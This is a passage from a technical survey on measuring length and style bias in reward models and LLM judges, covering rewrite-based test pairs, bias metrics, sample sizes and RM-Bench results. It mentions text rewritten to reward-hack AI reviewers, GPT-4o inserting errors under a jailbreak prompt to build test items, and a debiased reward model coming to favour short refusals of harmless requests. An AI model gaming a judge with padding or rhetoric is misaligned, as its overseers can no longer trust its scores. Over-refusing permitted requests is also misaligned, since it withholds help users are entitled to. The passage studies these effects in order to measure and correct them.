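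The case for an artefact rests mainly on one model, FsfairX. Another of the three models also had little length bias, but Park and colleagues had designed it that way, so its result is better evidence about their training than about the evaluation of other models. Even FsfairX may have had some length bias, since Reber and colleagues credit the model by Park and colleagues with removing "the remaining length bias", which implies that RATE had found some. Reber and colleagues did not test the older reward models whose scores Singhal and colleagues found to follow length closely.

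Newer models are a poor guide to those older ones. Fein and colleagues corrected for length in recent reward models from Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI, using a probe, a simple model fitted to a reward model's internal activity. The correction mostly raised the scores of long responses, by up to 20% in one model, and they describe it as reducing an overcorrection. They expected small corrections because the developers had trained these models to have no length bias. A small or negative length effect in such a model may simply mean the training worked.

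RATE also can't show whether a preference for length is warranted. To find out, Bharadwaj and colleagues later collected human votes on pairs made with RATE.

### Shortening and lengthening are not mirror images

The assumption that errors don't depend on direction is reasonable for typos, since GPT-4o corrects spelling whichever way it is rewriting. It is harder to accept for length, because a rewriter can lengthen a text and keep every fact, but often has to drop some to shorten it and can't restore them later from the shortened text alone. This concern follows from the theorem's assumptions, and nobody has measured how often facts are lost this way in RATE's length pairs.

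In one experiment on helpfulness, the second rewrite didn't restore content that the first had removed. The original answer lists five hit songs from the early 2000s. GPT-4o's less helpful version reads "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When asked to make that sentence more helpful, GPT-4o wrote a friendlier introduction but no list. ArmoRM scored the original 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second 0.068. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.043, while the double-rewrite estimate is only 0.009, because neither of the texts it compares includes the songs. Reber and colleagues also note that the rewriter never saw the prompt, so it couldn't have known what the list was for.

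To see how losses like this would change an estimate of length's effect, suppose the earlier reward model still adds 0.1 for length and nobody makes typos, but every shortening deletes a fact worth 0.3. Lengthening adds only padding.

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1.0 | 1.1 (long) | 0.7 (short) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
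| Long answer | 1.1 | 0.7 (short) | 0.8 (long) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | | | | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second rewrite corrects the estimate for the long answer, because both rewrites lack the fact and differ only in padding. For the short answer, it introduces an error, because it compares a complete long version with a short version that has lost something. The error has moved from one group to the other, and the average is as wrong as before.

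The error in this example exaggerates the effect of length. If lost facts were the main problem with RATE, the true effect of length would be even smaller than its estimates, which would strengthen the case for an artefact. The loss is probably smaller than in the table for answers that started out short, since a rewriter shortening a padded text can cut the padding first.

An error in the other direction would be more damaging to the claim. Suppose GPT-4o's longer versions are slightly repetitive, and the reward model scores them 0.1 lower for that. In both groups the long text then loses 0.1 and the short one loses nothing, so a real reward of 0.1 for length disappears from the estimate. If the question is whether padding raises the score, this penalty can reasonably be counted as part of the effect, because repetition is what extra length without extra content looks like. But an estimate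 that includes the penalty doesn't show whether the reward model would favour a longer answer that was equally well written.

The one complete length example in the appendix fits this second kind of error better than the first. The question is why shaking your limbs after stretching feels good. The original answer has 71 words, the lengthened version has 117, and the version shortened from that has 56. The shortened version drops a link but keeps the explanation mostly intact. ArmoRM scored the three answers 0.113, 0.127 and 0.138, in that order, so the single-rewrite estimate is 0.013 in favour of length and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.011 against it.

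Grammar is probably part of the reason. The original has a garbled clause about opposing muscles, and both rewrites repair it. The longer rewrite also ends by repeating, in 16 words, that shaking makes people feel better, which could explain why it scored below the shorter one. The two estimates also cover different length gaps, 46 words for the single rewrite and 61 for the double rewrite, because GPT-4o cut more words than it had added.

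### Evidence on the direction of errors

The eight ELI5 examples provide a rough test of whether shortening does lasting damage. If the round trip changed only the polish, long and short answers should both end up reading like GPT-4o's prose. All four short answers scored higher after the round trip, by 0.025 on average. The four long answers lost 0.009 on average, with two scoring slightly higher and two clearly lower. This difference could mean that shortening removed something valuable from the long answers, or that they were better written to begin with and had less to gain from a rewrite.

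Research on text compression supports the idea that shortening a text loses particular kinds of content. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), language models drop exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first when they summarize. In a test of five texts in *SemanticZip* (2026), about four-fifths of the content, weighted by importance, survived when a language model expanded a heavily abbreviated version. Texts restored this way can be fluent but wrong, according to *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026). These studies shorten texts much more severely than RATE does, so they show which facts are at risk but are little help in estimating how many GPT-4o loses when it trims a forum answer.

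Edits in opposite directions also often fail to have opposite effects on a reward model. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to suggest which behaviours a reward model had rewarded in a response. They then had another model add each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. When FsfairX was the reward model, adding the behaviour raised the score in 65% of cases and removing it lowered the score in 59%, but both happened in only 48%. In about 27% of cases, only one of the two edits had the expected effect. This is only indirect evidence against the second assumption, because the two edits were made to different responses and few of the edits concerned length.

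A different design avoids the chain of rewrites by rewriting the same original in opposite directions. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) used language models to rewrite 120 research papers this way and other models to review the results. More formal technical language raised the average score by 0.142, and plainer language also raised it, by 0.034. Comparing the two rewrites shows an advantage of 0.108 for formal language, whereas comparing only the plainer version with the original would suggest that plain language helps.

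The same design would work for length, with a longer and a shorter version of every response. It would correct for polish as well as RATE does, and mistakes in one version would not carry over to the other. But it would handle lost facts worse than RATE does. In the last worked example, every pair would compare a complete long text with a short one that lacks a fact, so the estimate would be 0.4 for all responses instead of for half of them.

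Researchers can also try to prevent the loss. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026), a method for combining the scores of several LLM judges, includes rewrites that make a text more concise. Shin and Sala instruct the rewriter to keep all claims and numbers, and they discard rewrites that fail automatic checks. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a filter that rejects a shortened response if it shares too few words with the original or, for some subjects, if a number is missing. Such filters would catch a missing dose in a medical answer. They would probably miss a deleted reason for taking the medicine with food, and they don't correct for changes in polish, so they would work best together with a second rewrite.

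Even with perfect filters, "longer" would be ambiguous. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that any edit to a text combines the intended change with the particular words used to make it, so the effect of the change alone isn't uniquely defined. RATE's instruction to make an answer longer doesn't specify whether GPT-4o should explain, repeat or pad. Reber and colleagues accept that a different instruction would measure a different attribute. One remedy in *Compared to What?* is to make the change in several ways and check whether the effect stays the same. For length, that could mean separately estimating the effects of padding, repetition and fuller explanation.

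Statistical adjustment is another option. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) propose residualization, which broadly means removing the part of the data that other features of the text can predict before estimating the effect. That could reduce the influence of tone or formatting. But if extra words nearly always bring extra information, little variation in length will remain after adjusting for information.

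All of these corrections work best when the effect is large. Shin and Sala show that, for their method, the rewrites' systematic errors have to be small compared with the judges' real sensitivity to the attribute, and that collecting more pairs reduces only random error. In the ELI5 examples, the double-rewrite estimate was 0.002, while a single round trip through GPT-4o changed the score of a short answer by 0.025. If the side effects of lengthening and shortening differed by even a tenth of that amount, the difference would be as large as the estimate.

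## Turning judgements on matched pairs into a measure of bias

For each matched pair, an LLM judge gives a single verdict, while a reward model gives two numbers. To measure length bias, researchers have to combine the results from many pairs into one score. They can do this in several ways, and the same model can appear to favour longer responses on one score and shorter responses on another.

### Five scores

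Suppose a diagnostic suite has $N$ matched pairs, and let $\Delta_i$ be a reward model's score for the longer response in pair $i$ minus its score for the shorter one. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the longer response scores higher:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For an LLM judge, the statement is that the judge picks the longer response.

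The miscalibration rate compares the model's choices with people's. If $H_i$ is 1 when most voters prefer the longer response in pair $i$ and 0 when they don't, the rate is

$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - H_i\,\big|$$

Bharadwaj and colleagues use both rates. Neither reflects the size of the score difference. The mean score difference, $\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Delta_i$, does, but reward models use different scales, so a difference of 0.5 may be large for one model and trivial for another.

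Reversal rates require a rival response to the same prompt. A judge compares a response with its rival, researchers change the length of the response, and the judge compares the two again. If $v_i$ is the verdict before the edit and $v_i'$ the verdict after it, the reversal rate is

$$\text{Reversal} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[v_i' \neq v_i]$$

Zhou and colleagues count only verdicts that were right before the edit. Their bias sensitivity rate is

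$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[v_i = y_i \text{ and } v_i' \neq y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[v_i = y_i]}$$

where $y_i$ is the human label. The condition excludes comparisons that the judge already got wrong, so the rate doesn't count those mistakes as length bias.

### Ten invented pairs

Each row of the table below gives a reward model's scores for a short response, a padded version of it, and a rival response. The last two columns show people's choices.

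| Pair | Short | Long | Rival | Short or long? | Short or rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Short | Rival |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Short | Rival |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 | Long | Short |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | Short | Rival |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | Short | Short |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | Long | Short |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Short | Short |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Short | Short |
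| 9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Long | Rival |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | Short | Short |

The long version scores higher in the first six of the ten pairs, so the skew rate is 60%. But the mean score difference is −0.1, because the four penalties for padding are larger in total than the six bonuses. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so the skew rate is more relevant there. Reinforcement learning also uses their size, which makes the mean difference more relevant.

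People prefer the long version in three of the ten pairs, so the human skew rate is 30%. The model disagrees with them in pairs 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, which gives it a miscalibration rate of 50%. This rate cannot be lower than the gap between the two skew rates, which is 30 points here, but it can be much higher. A model that preferred the long version in three pairs would match the human skew rate, but its miscalibration rate would be 60% if people preferred the short version in all three.

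Padding reverses the verdict in pairs 1, 2, 5 and 7, a reversal rate of 40%. That rate depends partly on the rivals' scores. In pair 4, the model adds 0.2 for padding, as it does in pair 1, but the rival is too far ahead for this to reverse the verdict. With closer rivals, the same model would have a higher reversal rate.

The reversal in pair 7 goes against the padded response, but the reversal rate counts it the same as the others. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports that when judges changed their verdict after a response was rewritten in an emotional tone, 97% of the changes went against the rewritten response. When a fake citation was added instead, 89% did. A reader could mistake a high reversal rate for a bias towards emotional tone or citations when the judges mostly ruled against them.

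Eight of the original verdicts were right, and padding made three of them wrong, so the BSR is 37.5%. The BSR leaves out pair 5, where the bonus for padding turned a wrong verdict into a right one.

### Ties and presentation order

Reward models rarely give two different responses exactly the same score, so ties are mainly a problem with LLM judges and people. Suppose an LLM judge sees ten matched pairs in both orders. It picks the longer response both times in four pairs and the shorter one both times in one. In three pairs it picks whichever comes first, and in the last two it calls a tie both times. Its skew rate could be any of these:

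- 80%, if researchers keep only the five pairs with a consistent winner.
- 65%, if they count a tie or a split verdict as half a win for each response.
- 40%, if they divide the consistent wins for the longer response by all ten pairs.

Counting a tie as half a win is usually the safest choice, because a judge that always calls a tie then gets 50%. Bharadwaj and colleagues allowed their LLM judges to call a tie, but their formula counts a tie as a win for the shorter response, so a judge that always called a tie would seem to prefer the shorter response every time.

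Allowing ties doesn't necessarily make a judge more consistent. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) measured how often judges changed their verdict when two summaries swapped places. Without a tie option, GPT-5-mini reversed its preference in 42% to 46% of cases over three runs. Adding the option lowered this to 31% to 37%, but the model then often called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. With those cases included, its verdict changed 57% to 59% of the time.

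*Judging the Judges* found that newer judges have little overall preference for either position, but the summaries suggest that order can still decide many individual verdicts between similar responses. The responses in a matched pair are similar by design. Showing each pair in both orders doesn't remove these inconsistent verdicts, which pull the skew rate towards 50% and can inflate a reversal rate.

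### Comparing reward models with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected both human votes and model verdicts on matched pairs. For length, they took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o answered each question, lengthened its answer, and then shortened the longer version. Following RATE, the researchers compared the two rewrites.

Three crowdworkers from the United States or Britain voted on each pair. They could pick either response or call a tie, and had to explain their choice briefly. After the researchers removed pairs without a clear majority for one response, 89 length pairs remained.

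The researchers tested three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models of different sizes. All four reward models were trained on the same Skywork collection of 80,000 preference pairs. On average, they preferred the longer response in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for the human majority.

The miscalibration rate for length was roughly 42%, judging by the averages and confidence intervals in the paper. Together with the skew rates, this implies that in about 34 of every 100 pairs the model preferred the longer response while people preferred the shorter one, and that the reverse happened in about 8. Most of the disagreement was therefore in the direction expected from a length bias.

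The LLM judges also disagreed with people on some features. They preferred responses that flattered or agreed with the user in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

Shortening was always GPT-4o's last step, so the short version in any pair may have lost facts, which would justify the reward models' preference for the long one. But the human voters usually preferred the short version, so lost facts probably didn't matter much to them, though a reward model might still have penalized the loss more heavily.

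### The exercise example

The paper illustrates its length edit with two answers to a question about the health benefits of exercise. The short answer has 10 words and names three benefits: a healthier heart and circulation, stronger muscles, and less stress. The long one has 41 words and covers the same benefits, but it also makes these changes:

- It recommends aerobic exercise such as jogging or cycling, for at least 30 minutes a day.
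- It attributes stronger muscles to resistance training.
- It mentions the stress hormone cortisol.
- It uses technical phrases such as "muscular fortification".
- It adds a hedge, since people now only "may" experience the benefits.

The two answers differ in more than length, so a judge could reasonably prefer the long one for its practical advice or the short one for its plain language. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested for jargon bias, and people preferred the version with more jargon in only 20.9% of the jargon pairs. If the length pairs resembled this example, some of the votes for shorter responses may have been votes against jargon.

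This example is only an illustration. The pairs in the experiment may have fewer differences besides length, because GPT-4o was told to change only the length.

### Why the target is the human skew rate

A skew rate of 50% is the right target only if the longer and shorter responses are equally good on average. Padding can make a response worse, but a longer version can also be clearer, so Bharadwaj and colleagues compare each model's judgements with people's judgements of the same pairs.

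The size of a bias depends on whether the reward models are compared with 50% or with people. The models preferred responses with lists and other visible structure 89.5% of the time, which would be by far their worst bias if measured against 50%. But people preferred the structured versions about as often, and the models' miscalibration rate for structure was only 12.6%, the lowest of the five features. Length bias looks larger when the models are compared with people, because their preference for longer responses is about 10 points above 50% but 26 points above the human rate.

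People can have the same bias as the model. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found strong preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis in human evaluators as well as in GPT-4 and leading reward models. A model that agrees with people about structure may just have learned their bias.

For length, the effect of this objection depends on the direction of the human bias. If the crowdworkers were biased towards longer responses, an unbiased group would have chosen them less than 33.7% of the time, and the reward models would be more biased than they seem. If the crowdworkers were biased towards shorter responses, the reward models would be less biased than they seem. This second case is possible because the crowdworkers earned a dollar per task however long they took, which gave them a reason to prefer short responses. A user studying for an exam might be more willing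 to read a long one.

### How reliable the votes are

The voters also disagreed a lot. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 71.9% for length, the lowest of the five features. They count a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so this works out to 14 unanimous votes and 75 split ones. If the three voters had chosen at random, they would have been unanimous on about 22 of the 89 pairs.

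The majority chose the shorter response in 59 pairs and the longer one in 30. A split that uneven would rarely happen by chance, so the votes as a whole still contain information. But the label for any single pair is unreliable. This affects the miscalibration rate, which depends on every label, more than the human skew rate, which is an average.

To see how much this can matter, suppose that 60% of all readers prefer the shorter response in every pair. A reward model that has learned this perfectly will score the shorter response slightly higher every time, so its skew rate is 0%. Three random voters, however, will produce a majority for the longer response with probability

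$$0.4^3 + 3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 \approx 0.35$$

The human skew rate and the perfect model's miscalibration rate would both be about 35%, so a model can miss both targets without making a mistake.

A better test would use the size of the score difference. Researchers could convert $\Delta_i$ into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula and compare it with the share of readers who prefer the longer response. The perfect model in the example would pass this test. The test would need more than three votes per pair, or a way of pooling pairs with similar predictions.

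Unreliable votes are a poor explanation for the main result, though. Random voting pulls the human skew rate towards 50%, so it would make the gap between people and the reward models look smaller.

### How many pairs a suite needs

If a model has a skew rate of $\hat p$ on $n$ pairs, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If judges choose the longer response in 60 of 100 matched pairs, the margin of error is 9.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 50.4% to 69.6%. Their preference for longer responses could therefore be strong or almost absent.

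With 89 pairs and a skew rate of 60.1%, the interval runs from 49.9% to 70.3%, which just includes 50%. Averaging four reward models should narrow it somewhat, but not as much as four times the number of pairs would, because the models scored the same pairs and were trained on the same data. The 26-point gap between the models and people is much clearer. Its interval would run from about 12 to 41 points even if the two rates came from separate samples of 89 pairs. The evidence for a length bias in these models therefore depends heavily on the comparison with people.

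The number of pairs needed to detect a true skew rate of $p$ is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the true rate is 50%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference.

| True skew rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

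Halving the distance between the true skew rate and 50% roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect the skew. A suite of 100 pairs would detect a true skew rate of 55% only about one time in six. Even if the suite shows no significant preference, the model may still have one large enough to matter in training, where a policy can exploit a small bonus over many updates.

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Asking a judge about the same pair ten times provides less evidence than asking about ten independent pairs, and so does using ten versions of the same answer about exercise.

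### The training data and a retraining experiment

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the biases in a sample of 2,500 records from the Skywork training data. When only one response used list formatting, it was the chosen response 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. A reward model could learn from such imbalances to favour lists or jargon.

This explanation works less well for length. On the matched pairs, the difference in length correlated at 0.67 with the reward models' choices but only −0.09 with people's. The correlation with human labels in the training sample was about as weak. The researchers suggest that reward models amplify subtle patterns in their training data, but amplifying a faint preference for shorter responses wouldn't produce a preference for longer ones. The reward models may have acquired that preference from the language models they were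 built on, from other features that tend to accompany length, or from training records outside the sample.

The researchers then tried to remove the bias with further training. They had GPT-4o lengthen rejected responses from the Skywork data and paired each with the original chosen response, which was still labelled as chosen. After training on 1,000 such pairs, the reward models' skew rate for length fell by 15.2 points (95% interval: 0.7 to 29.7). Their average scores on RewardBench barely changed.

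The miscalibration rate fell by 3.4 points, or about three pairs in 89 for each model. The interval runs from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0, so the experiment doesn't show that the training improved agreement with people on length. These intervals treat the results before and after training as if they came from different pairs. A paired analysis would probably be more precise, because most verdicts likely stayed the same.

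The skew rate fell by much more than the miscalibration rate. If every changed verdict went from the longer response to the shorter one, about 9 of every 15 changes brought the model into agreement with people, and the other 6 brought it into disagreement. Before training, people had preferred the shorter response in roughly 57% of the pairs in which the models preferred the longer one, so switching verdicts at random among those pairs would have produced agreement almost as often. The training seems mainly to have lowered the scores of long responses in general, without making the models much better at identifying which ones should score lower. This wouldn't be surprising, since the lengthened response was the rejected one in every new pair.

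Training on combined data for length, jargon and vagueness gave similar results for length. The skew rate fell to 45.2%, still above the human rate, and miscalibration fell by 3.6 points. For structure, where the models had already agreed with people, the same kind of training raised miscalibration from 12.6% to 17.3%, which the researchers describe as overcorrection.

### Right verdicts that turn wrong

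Zhou and colleagues' JudgeBiasBench tests whether length can outweigh a difference in quality. Each of its 291 length items has been edited to make the better response shorter and the worse one longer. The table shows how often six of the 18 judges and reward models agreed with the human label before the edit, and how many of those correct verdicts became wrong after it.

| Model | Right before the edit | BSR for length |
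|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| o4-mini | 89.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.3% | 66.0% |
| Auto-J-13B | 73.5% | 73.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 84.5% | 38.2% |

Accuracy before the edit is a poor guide to the effect of length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini were almost equally accurate, but o4-mini lost nearly three times as large a share of its correct verdicts after the edit. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues calculate confidence intervals only for all biases combined, but applying their method to the length items alone gives intervals of about 8% to 16% for Claude and 25% to 36% for o4-mini. The two reward models at the bottom of the table show a similar contrast.

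The BSR can't detect a bias towards short responses. After the edit, the better response is nearly always the shorter one, so a judge that picked the shorter response would rarely be wrong. A low BSR could therefore come from a judge that ignores length or one that penalises it.

BSR also counts only the verdicts that change from right to wrong. Across all the biases tested, the edits turned 288 of the newer Skywork model's right verdicts wrong, but they also turned 243 wrong verdicts right. The model's overall BSR of 11.4% therefore overstates the damage, since its total accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, 1,087 right verdicts turned wrong and only 118 wrong ones turned right.

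To compare the two directions, Zhou and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores the verdicts that stayed the same. If $b$ right verdicts turned wrong and $c$ wrong verdicts turned right, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

For the Skywork model this is $44^2/531 \approx 3.6$, which gives a p-value of 0.056, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. Some of the improvements may result from filtering by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which favours pairs whose better response is easy to recognise in its new form.

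The average gap between the scores shrank only slightly, by about 7%. The Skywork model scored the better response 9.15 points higher on average before the edits and 8.54 points higher afterwards. It still scored the better response clearly higher in most pairs, and most of the verdicts that changed had probably been close.

### How often GPT-4o changes its verdict

*Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study from Microsoft and Yonsei University, also uses reversals. Its method, HUB-J, looks for possible biases in cases where people and an LLM judge disagree. It then measures each bias's strength in cases where they agree, by editing the responses and recording how the verdicts shift. The judge's original verdict matches the human one in these cases, so using them serves the same purpose as the condition in the BSR.

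In a preprint posted in November 2026, researchers drew on 1,830 cases from five public datasets in which people unanimously disagreed with the judge, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). In separate held-out cases, changing the length of a response reversed GPT-4o's verdict 36.6% of the time, and recasting responses as comprehensive lists reversed it 39.4% of the time. A regression that estimates and subtracts the effect of such features corrected about 31.8% of the shifts attributed to bias.

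The 36.6% shows that edits that change length affect GPT-4o's verdicts, but not that GPT-4o favours longer responses. *Judging the Judges* measures the direction of the preference, with a positive score meaning a preference for longer responses. GPT-4o scored −0.04, Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, and three other judges scored between +0.24 and +0.44. These scores come from only about 50 pairs. If the judges never called a tie, chance alone could move a score by almost 0.28 in either direction, so neither negative score is good evidence of a preference for shorter responses.

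Both findings about GPT-4o could be correct. Its reversals may go in both directions and largely cancel out, or the edits may have changed enough besides length to affect close verdicts. Rewriting the same responses without changing their length would test the second explanation. If that reversed 30% of GPT-4o's verdicts, most of the 36.6% would be due to rewriting in general, whereas a result of 5% would make length a much more likely cause.

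## Testing length against known quality

GPT-4o's reversals could be due to the length of the edited responses or to an accompanying difference in quality. To separate these explanations, researchers can take questions with a known right answer, such as arithmetic problems, and write both right and wrong answers at different lengths. In this crossed design, a judge that follows length makes different choices from one that follows quality.

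### What different judges would choose

Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell. A researcher writes a right answer (1989) and a wrong one (1991), each in a short and a padded version. The table shows how often three simple judges would choose the right answer. The labels come from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models.

| Comparison | Follows length | Follows quality | Follows neither |
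|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: long right answer, short wrong answer | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Normal: both answers equally long | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Hard: short right answer, long wrong answer | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Accuracy on easy comparisons can't distinguish a judge that follows length from one that follows quality, and average accuracy can't distinguish a judge that follows length from one that guesses. Accuracy on hard comparisons distinguishes all three, but it can't reveal a bias toward shorter answers. A judge that always picked the shorter answer would get every hard comparison right and every easy one wrong. Nearly all the length items in EvalBiasBench and JudgeBiasBench are hard comparisons, so they have the same limitation.

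Real judges usually respond to both length and quality. If the two simply add up, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of choosing the right answer as

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(q + \ell d)$$

where $q$ is the weight of correctness, $\ell$ is the weight of length, and $d$ is 1 for easy comparisons, 0 for normal ones and −1 for hard ones. A judge with $q = 1$ and $\ell = 1.5$ is right in 92% of easy comparisons, 73% of normal ones and 38% of hard ones.

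The formula also works backwards. If $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, then

$$q = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{easy}}) + \operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{hard}})}{2}, \qquad \ell = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{easy}}) - \operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{hard}})}{2}$$

A debiasing method that only reduces $\ell$ will raise accuracy on hard comparisons and lower it on easy ones. A model gets better at recognising right answers only if $q$ increases, which would also raise its accuracy on normal comparisons.

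### Nine comparisons for each prompt

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts from four domains. For chat, GPT-4o answered factual questions and then, under a jailbreak prompt, inserted errors into its answers. Human annotators checked that the originals were right and the altered versions wrong. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o solutions to each problem and used known answers or unit tests to choose one right and one wrong. For safety, the right response refuses a harmful request or answers one that only sounds harmful, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game.

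These responses were detailed and used Markdown formatting. GPT-4o removed the formatting to create a plain detailed version, then summarised that to create a concise one. With three versions of the right response and three of the wrong one, each prompt gives nine comparisons:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
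| **Right: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Liu, Yao and colleagues illustrate the problem with three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to the correct one, which mentions quantum superposition, and 4.47 to an otherwise identical sentence that wrongly mentions entanglement. Adding a seven-word clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19 to 4.66, far more than the 0.01 difference between the correct and incorrect sentences.

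The three versions don't isolate length, though. The detailed version is longer than the concise one without adding Markdown, but it also contains more information, because the concise version is a summary. The Markdown version differs from the detailed one in formatting and often in length too. In the safety domain, right responses average 172 tokens in plain text and 385 with Markdown. Formatting marks alone are unlikely to account for that difference, so GPT-4o probably dropped some content when it removed them.

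Summarising can also leave out the one false fact that makes a response wrong, so a response labelled wrong may no longer be wrong. The wrong chat answers average 406 tokens in their plain detailed version and 40 in their concise one. The annotators checked the responses before the rewriting, so they wouldn't have caught this.

In chat, the wrong detailed answers are about 16% longer than the right ones, so a preference for length lowers accuracy even in the normal comparisons. In mathematics, right and wrong solutions of the same style have almost exactly the same average length.

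### Hard-split scores in 2026

When RM-Bench came out in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, then one of the best reward models, was right in only 46.6% of hard comparisons. This table shows newer measurements from two September 2026 papers. Liu and colleagues, who built the Arena-StyleConflict test set, measured the first five models. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model on Skywork preference data and reported the last figure in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

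| Reward model | Accuracy on hard comparisons |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Skywork data | 42.4% |

Most of these models are older or fairly small, so the table doesn't show how well today's strongest reward models perform. The highest score belongs to a small model in the Skywork V2 series, whose developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. Wang, Donoway and Murfet call the series state of the art in resisting length and formatting bias on RM-Bench.

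The Gemma model was right in 87.6% of easy comparisons, 70.6% of normal ones and 42.4% of hard ones. For mathematics, the gap was wider, at 88.7%, 60.6% and 21.4%. Applying the formulas above to the mathematics figures gives $q = 0.38$ and $\ell = 1.68$, so a difference in style counts more than four times as much as a difference in correctness. With $q = 0.38$, the simple formula predicts that the model will be right in 59.4% of normal comparisons, close to the actual 60.6%.

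Style affects the model's choices much less when it can easily recognise the right response. On harmful requests, where the right response is a refusal, the model chose correctly in 99.1% of easy comparisons and 96.9% of hard ones. A low score on hard comparisons can therefore reflect a weak grasp of the subject as well as a strong preference for style.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet tried to remove the bias by changing how much each training pair counted. They estimated how each pair affected the model's loss on RM-Bench, gave more weight to pairs that seemed to help with hard comparisons, and retrained the model. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points, to 56.6%, but accuracy on easy ones fell by 14.0 points. Accuracy on normal comparisons fell slightly, from 70.6% to 69.1%, so the model relied less on style but did not get better at recognising right answers. Some of the gain on hard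 comparisons is also to be expected, because the researchers used RM-Bench to choose the weights.

Other corrections show the same trade-off. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), existing methods consistently improve accuracy on hard comparisons and reduce it on easy ones. The paper's own method largely avoids the loss on easy comparisons, although it slightly lowered one model's (FsfairX) score on hard ones.

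Lower accuracy on easy comparisons isn't necessarily harmful, since a model that follows style gets some of them right because of style rather than quality. But a correction can go too far. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet weighted the training pairs by length alone, the model became more accurate on hard comparisons than on easy ones, which suggests it now favored the plainer responses.

Their main method also reduced accuracy on harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 96.3% to 52.2% on easy comparisons. The right response to such a request is a full answer, and the wrong one is a refusal. Refusals are usually short, so a model that has learned to penalize length will often choose them. The researchers traced much of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal.

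### Separating formatting from length

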